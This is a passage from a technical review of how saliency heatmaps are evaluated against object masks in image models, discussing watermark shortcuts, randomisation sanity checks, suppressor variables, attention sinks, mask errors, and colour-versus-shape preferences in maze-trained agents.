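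Deconvolution was the exception, because its scores depended on the lightness of the photograph mainly after confounded training, when they were slightly higher for both darkened and brightened photographs. They hardly depended on lightness after balanced training or training without any change in lightness. A method for finding shortcuts should behave this way, but in the watermark study deconvolution did not separate the confounded networks from the balanced ones, so this success may not carry over to other tasks.

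An object mask could not have revealed the lightness shortcut, because the shortcut covers the object and the background equally. The watermark study is the closer analogy for a foreground-to-background ratio. If a bird is brighter or more finely detailed than the sky behind it, these methods may give it a high r regardless of what the network has learned. Clark and colleagues raise the same concern about video games, where objects contrast sharply with a plain background, and about brain scans, where lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue.

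### How far the watermark result goes

Taking absolute values may have removed some of the difference between the networks. Suppose a confounded network gives the watermark's pixels positive scores totaling 3 for "dog", while a balanced network gives half of them scores totaling +1.5 and the other half scores totaling −1.5. Both absolute totals are 3, but the signed totals are 3 and 0. Clark and colleagues used absolute values because they wanted a measure of importance that was not tied to one class. Their result therefore applies most directly to ratios computed from absolute scores, and doesn't show that the signed maps were equally uninformative.

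The figure of 2% to 3% also makes the effect of training look smaller than it was. Clark and colleagues calculated it over the clean and watermarked copies together, so the large effect of adding a watermark counts as variance that training fails to explain. Their published means and standard errors allow a rough recalculation for the watermarked copies alone. On those, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 11% of the variance for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. (The same calculation on all the copies gives the published 2% and 3%.)

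All five methods gave the watermark a higher score in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, and every difference was statistically significant. Clark and colleagues accept that the watermark's informativeness and its novelty can both raise the score, and that they can't completely rule out either explanation. But a researcher with a single network could not use a difference this small. For a network without the shortcut, a score of 1.8 would be slightly high if the network had seen watermarks in training and low if it had not. The researcher would need a second network known to be free of the shortcut and otherwise matched to the first.

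A more serious limitation for the ratios discussed so far is that Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which Xu, Moayeri, Szandała and their colleagues all used. Grad-CAM works on the network's last grids of features, not on the pixel values, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour bright pixels in the same way. Clark and colleagues also left out the plain gradient and occlusion. Their networks had only three convolutional layers and started from random weights, whereas many published heatmaps come from large pretrained networks.

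Clark and colleagues reply that their architecture is standard, has good accuracy and resembles those in earlier work on watermarks. They add that even if heatmaps worked better in some other setting, users would have little guidance without a theory that predicts when to trust them. They used default settings for every method because ordinary users have no correct map to tune against.

They also note that they controlled the watermark but not the animals, so a cat or dog may have received as much importance as the watermark or more. A score of 2 leaves 76% of the saliency outside the watermark. The study shows that a salient feature can score high without being informative, but it does not show that informative features score low.

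### Heatmaps of randomised networks

Long before 2026, researchers worried that some heatmaps depend more on the picture than on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The other trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. That network can memorise its training set but can't learn what distinguishes the classes. If a method's heatmaps stay similar after either change, they can't be showing what the network learned about the classes.

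When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed. This version of the gradient method discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces clean, attractive maps. Even with randomised weights, its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed a recognisable bird.

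The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on whether the scores kept their signs. Maps of absolute values still resembled the originals after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation for signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The photograph heavily influenced which pixels had large scores, while the network's weights determined whether those scores counted for or against the class. Most ratios use only the size of the scores, or only the positive ones, so they discard much of what the network contributes.

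Multiplying by the input explains part of this. If every background pixel is exactly zero, its score is zero whatever the weights are, so r is infinite even for a random network. Adebayo and colleagues saw the effect most clearly on handwritten digits, which have a background of zeros.

Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why an untrained network can act as an edge detector. In their example, a single layer slides a 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. This pattern is the same across a patch of plain sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline shows up in the map even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

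#### What the randomisation tests miss

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task could have determined which methods failed. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map of a trained network would highlight it, and a random network may also respond to it because nothing else in the picture varies. The two maps would then look alike even if the method described both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the middle, could have the same effect.

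They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things than a random one would. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another task, pictures combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and produced a different map for the random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

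This evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps compared by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging heatmaps that way. It still shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tried can pass it. The original result remains relevant to someone computing r on centred photographs of birds, because they resemble the photographs on which guided backpropagation failed.

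Another objection is that noise passes the test easily. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that a common measure of similarity between two maps is very low when the maps are random and unrelated. A method that returned random dots would therefore appear highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps passed. When the researchers instead replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients.

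They also argue that a correct map should sometimes stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising only the layers above can't make the network respond to it, so a correct map gives the lake a low score both before and after. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer can leave the output largely unchanged. Binder was one of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, so he had a stake in the question, but both arguments hold regardless. Both arguments apply less to a network with random weights in every layer.

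*Playing the Network Backward* reports that some methods still keep the structure of their maps even after full randomisation. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, shows how this can mislead a comparison based on localisation. Randomising only the network's classifier left Grad-CAM maps with a rank correlation of 0.39 to the originals and SmoothGrad maps with one of 0.75. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 when the last block of features was random too, and dropped to 0.32 or below only after earlier blocks were also randomised. Yet SmoothGrad, whose maps depended less on what the top of the network had learned, pointed at the diseased part of the leaf more often than Grad-CAM did.

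The result also depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared heatmaps from a vision transformer before and after randomising all its weights. For the transformer's built-in map, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. If every value in two maps lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, however differently they rank the patches.

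Even with a good measure, passing Adebayo and colleagues' two tests is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the purpose at hand. Integrated Gradients may be an example. Its signed maps change when the weights are random, but in the watermark study its absolute scores hardly distinguished networks that had learned a shortcut from those that had not.

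### Background pixels that matter without predicting the class

A heatmap can also describe a network's calculation correctly and still mislead readers about what the network learned. This happens with suppressor variables, inputs that carry no information about the class but help the network interpret other inputs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with two inputs, which can stand for a two-pixel image.

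One pixel is on a bird and the other on the background. The bird's plumage contributes z, which is +1 for one species and −1 for the other. The light contributes η, which varies from picture to picture and has nothing to do with the species. The bird pixel records both, and the background pixel records only the light:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The background pixel alone is useless for telling the species apart. The bird pixel alone is useful but unreliable, because a dark bird in strong light can look like a pale bird in weak light. Subtracting one from the other removes the light:

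x₁ − x₂ = z

The best network therefore has weights of 1 and −1. The gradient map gives both pixels an absolute score of 1, so r = 1. With input times gradient, r depends on the light, even though the network stays the same and is always correct. For the +1 species, the pixels are 4 and 3 when η = 3, so r is 1.33. When η = 0.5, they are 1.5 and 0.5, so r is 3.

The ratio can also be far below 1. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the solution for any strength of the signal and the disturbance. If the light affects the bird pixel four times as strongly as the background pixel, the network has to multiply the background pixel by −4 to cancel the light. The background pixel doesn't predict the label, so it isn't a shortcut, but the gradient map has an r of 0.25, which would normally suggest that the network depends on a background shortcut.

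The heatmap is partly right, because the network does rely on the background pixel in one sense. If someone paints over that pixel and leaves the bird pixel alone, the output changes. But if the light changes, both pixels change together and the output stays the same. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use such cases to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They propose that for purposes such as finding shortcuts, a method should give a non-zero score only to features that are statistically associated with the label. The gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all fail this requirement in the two-input example.

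Removing pixels to check the heatmap doesn't resolve the problem. Without the background pixel, the network's output is z + η, and its mean squared error rises from zero to the variance of the light η (assuming η averages zero). A test that counts a pixel as important if removing it hurts performance would therefore mark the background pixel as important, just as the heatmap does. Wilming and colleagues derived the same result for a more general version with correlated noise.

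As an alternative, Haufe and others proposed in 2014 to calculate how each input varies with the network's output over a whole dataset. In the example, the covariance with the output is 1 for the bird pixel and 0 for the background pixel, as one would want. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions for non-linear models have done well in benchmarks. The calculation needs data as well as a network, because the same weights of 1 and −1 would mean something else if the two pixels were independent. Ordinary photographs are also difficult because a given pixel may show a bird in one picture and a branch in the next.

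It is not clear how common suppressors are in photographs. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects partly covering the target could act as suppressors. Clark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the theory, expected suppressors to matter in the balanced watermark data, where a network could learn to subtract a translucent logo over part of an animal. But the balanced networks gave the watermark the lowest scores of the three groups, so suppression can't be the main reason watermarks attracted saliency.

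### Attention that collects on empty patches

Heatmaps made from raw attention weights have their own problem. The weights in each attention step of a transformer must add up to 1, so the step has to put weight somewhere even when no patch has useful information. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that language models put much of this weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens were, and called them attention sinks.

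*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes a related effect in images. In several large vision transformers, a small number of patches had internal representations with unusually large values and received a lot of attention. They tended to lie in plain areas of background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. These patches held less information about their own part of the picture than ordinary patches did, and more about the picture as a whole. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network uses redundant patches as spare storage. When they trained the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that did not correspond to any part of the image, the unusual patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother.

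Models that combine images with text can also have sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image patches received high attention even when they were unrelated to the text, and that removing them had little effect on the answers.

A few such patches can change r a lot. Suppose an image has 36 patches on the object and 160 on the background, and each object patch receives, on average, four times as much attention as a background patch. The mass share is then 47% and r is 4. If half of all the attention moves to four patches of empty sky and the rest is distributed as before, the mass share drops to 24% and r to 1.4. If the four patches are instead on a plain part of the object, such as the side of a white ship, the mass share rises to 74% and r to 12. If registers take that half instead, r over the image patches stays at 4, because attention to every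 patch shrinks by the same factor.

A low ratio in such a case doesn't show that the network relies on the sky, because by the later layers a background patch may hold information from the object. The heatmap shows only where the patch is. A patch's contribution also depends on both its attention weight and a vector computed from the patch, which the network multiplies together. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.1 therefore adds less than one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1.

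The median attention per patch is less sensitive to a few extreme patches than the mean. In the example, using the median on each side of the outline would give a ratio of 4 wherever the four patches were. For a model that answers questions about images, one can also compare the attention maps for two unrelated questions about the same photograph. Patches that receive high attention for both questions are likely to be sinks, although patches on a large object relevant to both would show the same pattern.

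## Does the mask mark what the model should use?

The second premise is that the object mask marks what the model should use. Someone who traces the bat in a photograph of a baseball game assumes that a bat classifier should use the bat. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, point out that the classifier could instead rely on the hitter and the glove, which also help to identify the bat. A correct heatmap would then highlight the hitter and the glove, but score low against a mask of the bat.

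The annotator expects the model to use the bat, but the hitter and the glove also carry information about the label. The model could use any one or more of these. It could also use pixels that carry no information about the label, just as the network in the two-pixel example used a background pixel to cancel out the light. The model may need less than the mask covers, like the gull classifier that used only the beak.

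A mask records only what the annotator expects the model to use, so a low ratio can mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the model uses something else. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical images, describes overlap with the mask as a measure of plausibility, which is a fair name for agreement with an expectation. But it also calls the share of saliency outside the mask the "false positive attribution rate", although that saliency is false only if the model doesn't use that region.

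### Simulations with a known rule

Kim and colleagues made pictures simple enough that they could control what a network learned from them. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. A letter stands for the bat, a 10 by 10 box for the glove and a 4 by 4 box for the hitter. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, giving 12 combinations.

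The researchers choose a rule, label the pictures by it and train a network on them. Under one rule, the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise, so the letter is irrelevant. They then test the network on new pictures of every combination of objects. Some combinations differ by a single object, so comparing the network's outputs on them shows whether that object matters. The networks classified at least 90% of the new pictures correctly for every rule and combination, and usually nearly all of them.

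Two of the seven rules were simple and depended on one object, either the large box or the letter. The other five depended on several objects. In one of these, the label depended on the small box when the large box was present and on the letter otherwise.

For each rule, the researchers scored 15 variants of ten attribution methods by the mass share on the relevant objects, with 50% as the pass mark. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Under the complex rules, most averages were below 50%, although Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation narrowly passed. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule a network had learned.

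The black background probably helped the methods that multiply by the input, because they give black pixels a score of zero. None of the four methods that failed under the simple rules multiplies by the input. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below 50%, even under the simple rules.

Knowing the rule doesn't always determine what the mask should be. Suppose that, under the conditional rule above, the large box is present and the small box is missing. Kim and colleagues mark only the large box as relevant. But adding the small box would change the label, so its absence matters too, and a mask can't mark a missing object.

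Testing the network's answers can also miss changes in its scores. A letter that should be irrelevant might raise the probability of label 1 from 2% to 10% without ever changing the answer. A heatmap explains the score, so a little saliency on that letter could be correct. But this is unlikely to explain the worst failures. Under the same conditional rule, 13 of the 15 variants did worst on pictures with the large box and the letter B, and most of them put more saliency on the letter than on the box.

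### Questions and pasted objects

Two earlier benchmarks use more realistic pictures and control fewer things. CLEVR-XAI, a set of coloured shapes and questions from Arras and colleagues, contains 10,000 scenes with three to ten objects at random positions. Each question comes with a small program that finds the answer. To answer a question about the material of the tiny cyan sphere, the program has to pick out that sphere, which becomes the mask. For questions that compare or count objects, the program selects several sets of objects as it runs, and it isn't obvious which of them the mask should include, so Arras and colleagues made several masks, from narrow to wide.

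The table gives the mean mass share for simple questions that the network answered correctly, first for the object the question is about and then for all the objects in the scene.

| Method | Target object | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

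Layer-wise relevance propagation scores well above Integrated Gradients with the narrow mask, but the two score about the same with the wide one. Integrated Gradients puts 26% of its saliency on other objects. Some of that saliency may be in the right place, because a network has to tell the tiny cyan sphere apart from the other objects before it can say what the sphere is made of.

The 0.97 for Integrated Gradients is also partly due to the choice of baseline. Arras and colleagues got the best results with the average colour of the images as the baseline. That colour is close to the grey of the background, which keeps the background's scores near zero. With a black baseline, the share on the target object fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

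Arras and colleagues assumed that the target object is the right mask. To check this, they looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object. The shares hardly changed for the best methods. This is reassuring, but the check uses heatmaps to validate the masks that are supposed to test heatmaps. Arras and colleagues also acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which a network could use to judge an object's shape.

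The other benchmark tests reliance directly. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the test pictures. The benchmark is called BAM, and these are the two networks' accuracies:

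| Network | Full picture | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to name the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained to name the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Each network's accuracy drops to chance without the part of the picture it should use and rises slightly without the other part. The pictures and object masks are the same for both networks, but a high foreground-to-background ratio is right only for the network that should use the object.

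Yang and Kim therefore compared the mean saliency on the object between the two networks. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the heatmap methods they tested. They also trained classifiers to recognize ten kinds of scene, varying from one to ten the number of kinds that always contained a dog. When only bamboo forests contained the dog, removing it lowered accuracy on them from 97% to 78%. When seven or more kinds of scene contained it, removing it made little difference. Grad-CAM's saliency on the dog followed this change closely, while guided backpropagation kept outlining the dog whether or not it affected the classification.

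Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but did best among the heatmap methods in this BAM comparison, partly because the two benchmarks measure different things. CLEVR-XAI's objects are often small, and a coarse heatmap spills over their edges. When Arras and colleagues kept only objects of at least 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's mass share rose from 0.09 to 0.29, though any map's share should rise somewhat with larger objects. BAM's objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, and its score compares the same region in two networks, so spill that affects both equally cancels out.

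### Traffic signs and their surroundings

The object and the scene are independent in BAM but related on a real road, where a classifier could reasonably use the scene to help identify the object. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested how this relationship affects the saliency on the background, using rendered pictures of 82 German traffic signs.

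They made six datasets. In three of them, each sign appears in the surroundings where German traffic rules make it most likely. For example, wildlife warnings appear in nature and warnings about children appear in towns, while some signs can appear in either. In the other three, the program picks the surroundings at random. All six use the same 70 urban and 70 natural environments, which also provide the lighting.

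The three datasets of each kind differ in camera angle. The first shows every sign from the front. In the second, the standard deviation is 13.3 degrees for the camera's sideways rotation and 5 degrees for its up-and-down tilt. The third doubles both standard deviations. Each dataset has 500 training pictures and 600 test pictures per sign.

Sielemann and colleagues expected matched surroundings to increase saliency on the background because the surroundings would help predict the sign. They expected more varied camera angles to do the same, because a network might look at a sign's border to judge how the angle had distorted it. They also suspected that the variety of shapes would increase background saliency, since a network has to separate a sign from its background to see whether it is round or triangular.

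They trained two sizes of ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, and the older ResNet50 on each dataset. They then computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates the importance of regions by hiding different combinations of them. For Kernel SHAP, they divided each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 squares. Their "pixel ratio" is the positive saliency on the sign divided by all the positive saliency in the picture, so it is a mass share. (One passage of the paper instead describes the denominator as the total of the absolute values.)

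All the networks were scored on the same 16,400 test pictures, which show signs from the front in matched surroundings. The table gives the mean percentage of saliency on the sign after training with random or matched surroundings.

| Network | Camera variation | Kernel SHAP, random | Kernel SHAP, matched | Grad-CAM, random | Grad-CAM, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | None | 65.9 | 63.3 | 54.7 | 58.7 |
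| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | 65.4 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | 64.4 | 63.9 | 56.1 | 51.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | None | 63.7 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | 63.6 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | 64.3 | 62.9 | 84.4 | 76.7 |
| ResNet50 | None | 74.2 | 73.1 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| ResNet50 | Medium | 73.6 | 73.0 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| ResNet50 | High | 73.7 | 74.1 | 92.0 | 91.6 |

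Matched surroundings raised the share on the background in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The increase was at most 2.6 percentage points with Kernel SHAP but reached 12.8 with Grad-CAM. Sielemann and colleagues consider the trend significant because the confidence intervals are narrow, but each figure comes from a single trained network, so differences of half a percentage point could easily be due to the training run. The consistent direction and the large Grad-CAM differences for ConvNeXt-Tiny are better evidence for the trend than the narrow intervals. Camera variation had no clear effect.

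When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of one shape only, the share on the sign rose by 2.7 to 8.0 points. Even the smallest rise was larger than any effect of the surroundings under Kernel SHAP. The researchers suggest that a network that doesn't have to recognise the shape relies less on the area around the sign. That fits the result, but these networks also had only 25 signs to tell apart instead of 82, and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes.

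They also found that rectangular signs had the highest shares, followed by round and then triangular ones. The order stayed the same with finer Kernel SHAP grids, although the shares fell. Some of the difference between shapes is probably due to area. A circle fills 79% of the square around it and a triangle fills half of its bounding box, so even a uniform map would put less saliency on a triangle than on a circle or rectangle of the same height and width.

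The networks trained with matched surroundings were more accurate on matched test pictures in all 18 comparisons, which covered three networks, three camera settings and two stages of training. The gains were at most 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of 49,200 pictures. On test pictures with random surroundings, the same networks did worse by up to 0.08 points. Accuracy was above 99% throughout, so the background had little room to improve it.

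Sielemann and colleagues conclude that saliency on the background is not necessarily a fault, because it can come from a useful correlation or from the need to see a sign's outline. Whether the correlation is desirable depends on where the classifier will be used. For example, wildlife warnings are rare at the edge of a city, but a driver still needs to know about them.

### A high share as a fault

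Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) went further in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, treating a high share of saliency on the object as a problem. They studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, and collected 7,934 ordinary photographs that lead detectors to make confident mistakes. On these photographs, one leading detector mistook a shark for an aeroplane, and its score on the standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 53.4 to 13.6.

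To find out why, Lau and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a smaller version of the detector on 1,000 photographs and measured the share of saliency inside the predicted box, which was more than half for most kinds of object. In a separate test, replacing the background barely changed the predictions. They concluded that detectors use context too little, since a detector that noticed the water should have been less sure about the aeroplane.

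The background test supports the claim that the detectors mostly ignored the background, but it is less clear that this was a fault. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that being unaffected by the background is usually good, and Arras and colleagues cite the opposite failure, in which classifiers miss a cow because it is on a beach. Context hurts in that case, although it helps with the shark. The heatmap experiment covered only one detector, so it can't show whether detectors that use more context make fewer such mistakes.

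*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) uses the share in the opposite way, treating saliency inside the box as a sign of a good heatmap. By that standard, Lau and colleagues' result would count in favour of Integrated Gradients.

A test that measures real reliance can still penalise a correct heatmap if it assumes that only the object should matter. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) describes a test for heatmaps of segmentation models. The test hides the pixels outside the object's mask that the heatmap scores highest, then measures how much the model's score for the object changes. It counts a large change against the heatmap, as "undesired sensitivity". But such a change means that the model relies on those pixels, so the heatmap was right to highlight them and any fault is in the model.

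### Errors in the mask

Even when the object is the right thing to mark, the mask may be off by a few pixels. *Audit After Segmentation* (2026), which covers ways to check masks without a reference, looks for masks that are slightly too large or too small, among other errors. Such errors can change r a lot, especially when the object is small.

Suppose a 64 by 64 picture contains a 10 by 10 box, as in Kim and colleagues' simulations, and the box is away from the edges. A sharp heatmap gives every pixel in the box a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.01. A blurred heatmap is the same except that pixels in the two-pixel border just outside the box score 0.5. The mask is then widened by two pixels on each side, from 10 by 10 to 14 by 14.

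| Heatmap | r, exact mask | r, widened mask | Mass share, exact mask | Mass share, widened mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 52 | 71% | 72% |
| Blurred | 46 | 76 | 53% | 79% |

Widening the mask nearly halves r for the sharp map, because the 96 pixels it adds to the object have almost no saliency. For the blurred map, r rises by about two thirds, because the saliency that spread past the object's edge now counts as object instead of background. On both measures, the sharp map looks better with the exact mask and the blurred map with the wider one.

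Some researchers widen their masks. *The Weighting Game* (2022) extends each mask by four pixels in every direction before computing the mass share. This more than triples the area of a 10 by 10 object but adds only 17% to a 100 by 100 one. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) instead softens the mask's edge, because the network's internal responses extend slightly beyond the object. Softening the edge had a small measured effect.

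Saliency just outside the mask may fall on pixels the model uses to detect the object's outline, since an outline depends on the contrast between the object and its surroundings. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) reports that when an object is hidden to see how a model's answer changes, covering only the object's exact pixels leaves a silhouette from which the model can often still identify it. Covering the whole bounding box removes the silhouette but can also hide neighbouring objects. Boxes trimmed to avoid those neighbours gave the best results.

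One way to handle the edge is to score it separately. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses a radius of six pixels to divide pictures of plants into the plant's core, a band around its boundary and the remaining background. It finds the plants by their brightness, which causes problems if the model also uses brightness. In the example above, excluding the two-pixel ring from both the foreground and background means gives r = 100 for both the sharp and blurred maps. The saliency in the ring then needs to be reported separately, since it could be spill or a sign that the model uses the outline.

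Errors in masks from another network can also bias the results. For their background test, Lau and colleagues used masks from Mask R-CNN, which detects and outlines objects, and kept only the object detected with the highest confidence in each photograph. If an outline included some of the surroundings, those surroundings stayed in the picture when the background changed, which would make the model look less dependent on context than it was. The test excluded objects that Mask R-CNN missed or detected with low confidence.

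The mask can even come from the saliency map itself. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of models that trace blood vessels in medical scans, uses a filter to find the bright blob in each saliency map, then compares the saliency inside the blob with the saliency around it. This ratio measures how concentrated the map is, so it would be high whether or not the blob lay on a vessel.

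## When the object's colour and its mask coincide

The third premise is that saliency inside the mask identifies which property of the object the model uses. This premise fails when the model could use either of two properties that occupy the same pixels, such as a bird's colour and its shape. Colour can also distort the score, because some attribution methods multiply by pixel values and some masks come from colour thresholds.

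### Yellow lines and yellow gems

Suppose an agent in a maze always receives its reward at a yellow line. It could learn to find yellow things or line-shaped things and earn the same reward either way. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents this way, then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned the colour.

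Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They first found that the original test was flawed because shrinking the agent's picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This version also cut training time from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, making it practical to train hundreds of agents.

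They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They ran each agent through 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of the mazes counts as a full preference. They also counted steps to check that the agents could still find their way, since a trained agent needs about 4 and a random one about 96.

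Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A simple preference for yellow can't explain this change, because neither line is yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is that the agents learned to detect the goal through a particular colour channel. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green.

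| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red line | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 1 | 0 |

During training, either the red or the green channel is enough to find the line. An agent that uses only one of these channels gets no signal from a line of the other colour, so it goes to the gem. The choice of channel is arbitrary and can change with the training seed.

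But the green channel alone doesn't explain why many agents preferred the green line to the gem, because both objects have full brightness in that channel. The preference must depend on something else, presumably shape or size. These agents may have learned to find a line in the green channel, a feature that combines colour and shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the red and green lines gave different results in the first experiment because the colours of the background textures were unevenly distributed over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines became much more similar. When choosing between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both channels.

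If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variance in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on black, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since yellow and red lines look the same in the red channel. Instead, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why. The green in the yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it, because the goal never contained green during training. The researchers suggest that in other tests, these agents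 may have mistaken blue and green lines for walls.

Retraining can also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line on a black background, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent.

#### What the maze results imply for ratios

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured behaviour and computed no saliency maps, so what their results mean for ratios is an inference. Suppose one detector adds up the red values in the picture, another adds up the green values, and a third averages the two totals. For a pixel of the yellow line, input times gradient gives these three channel scores:

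- red detector: 1, 0, 0
- green detector: 0, 1, 0
- average of both: 0.5, 0.5, 0

The scores add up to 1 in each case, and the black background scores zero, so all three detectors have a mass share of 100% on the yellow line. A detector of line shapes would have the same share if its saliency stayed on the line's own pixels. But the detectors would respond differently to a green line beside a yellow gem.

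Even if an experiment shows which property one agent uses, another agent trained the same way from a different seed may use a different property and still have the same ratio.

The maze is an extreme case, because its objects have pure colours and its pictures vary little. As Ramanauskas and Şimşek note, real images rarely have colours that fill one or two channels and leave the rest empty. A yellow bird in a photograph has some blue in it, and its feathers vary in brightness. But adding up the saliency inside the bird's outline still can't separate the effect of its colour from the effect of its shape.

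### When the score depends on pixel values

A model that only adds up the brightness of every pixel treats all pixels alike, so it cannot distinguish the object from the background. If a picture has 20 object pixels with a value of 1 and 80 background pixels with a value of 0.1, the model outputs 20 + 8, or 28.

The gradient is 1 at every pixel, so the plain gradient gives r = 1. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which is 1 on the object and 0.1 on the background, so r = 10.

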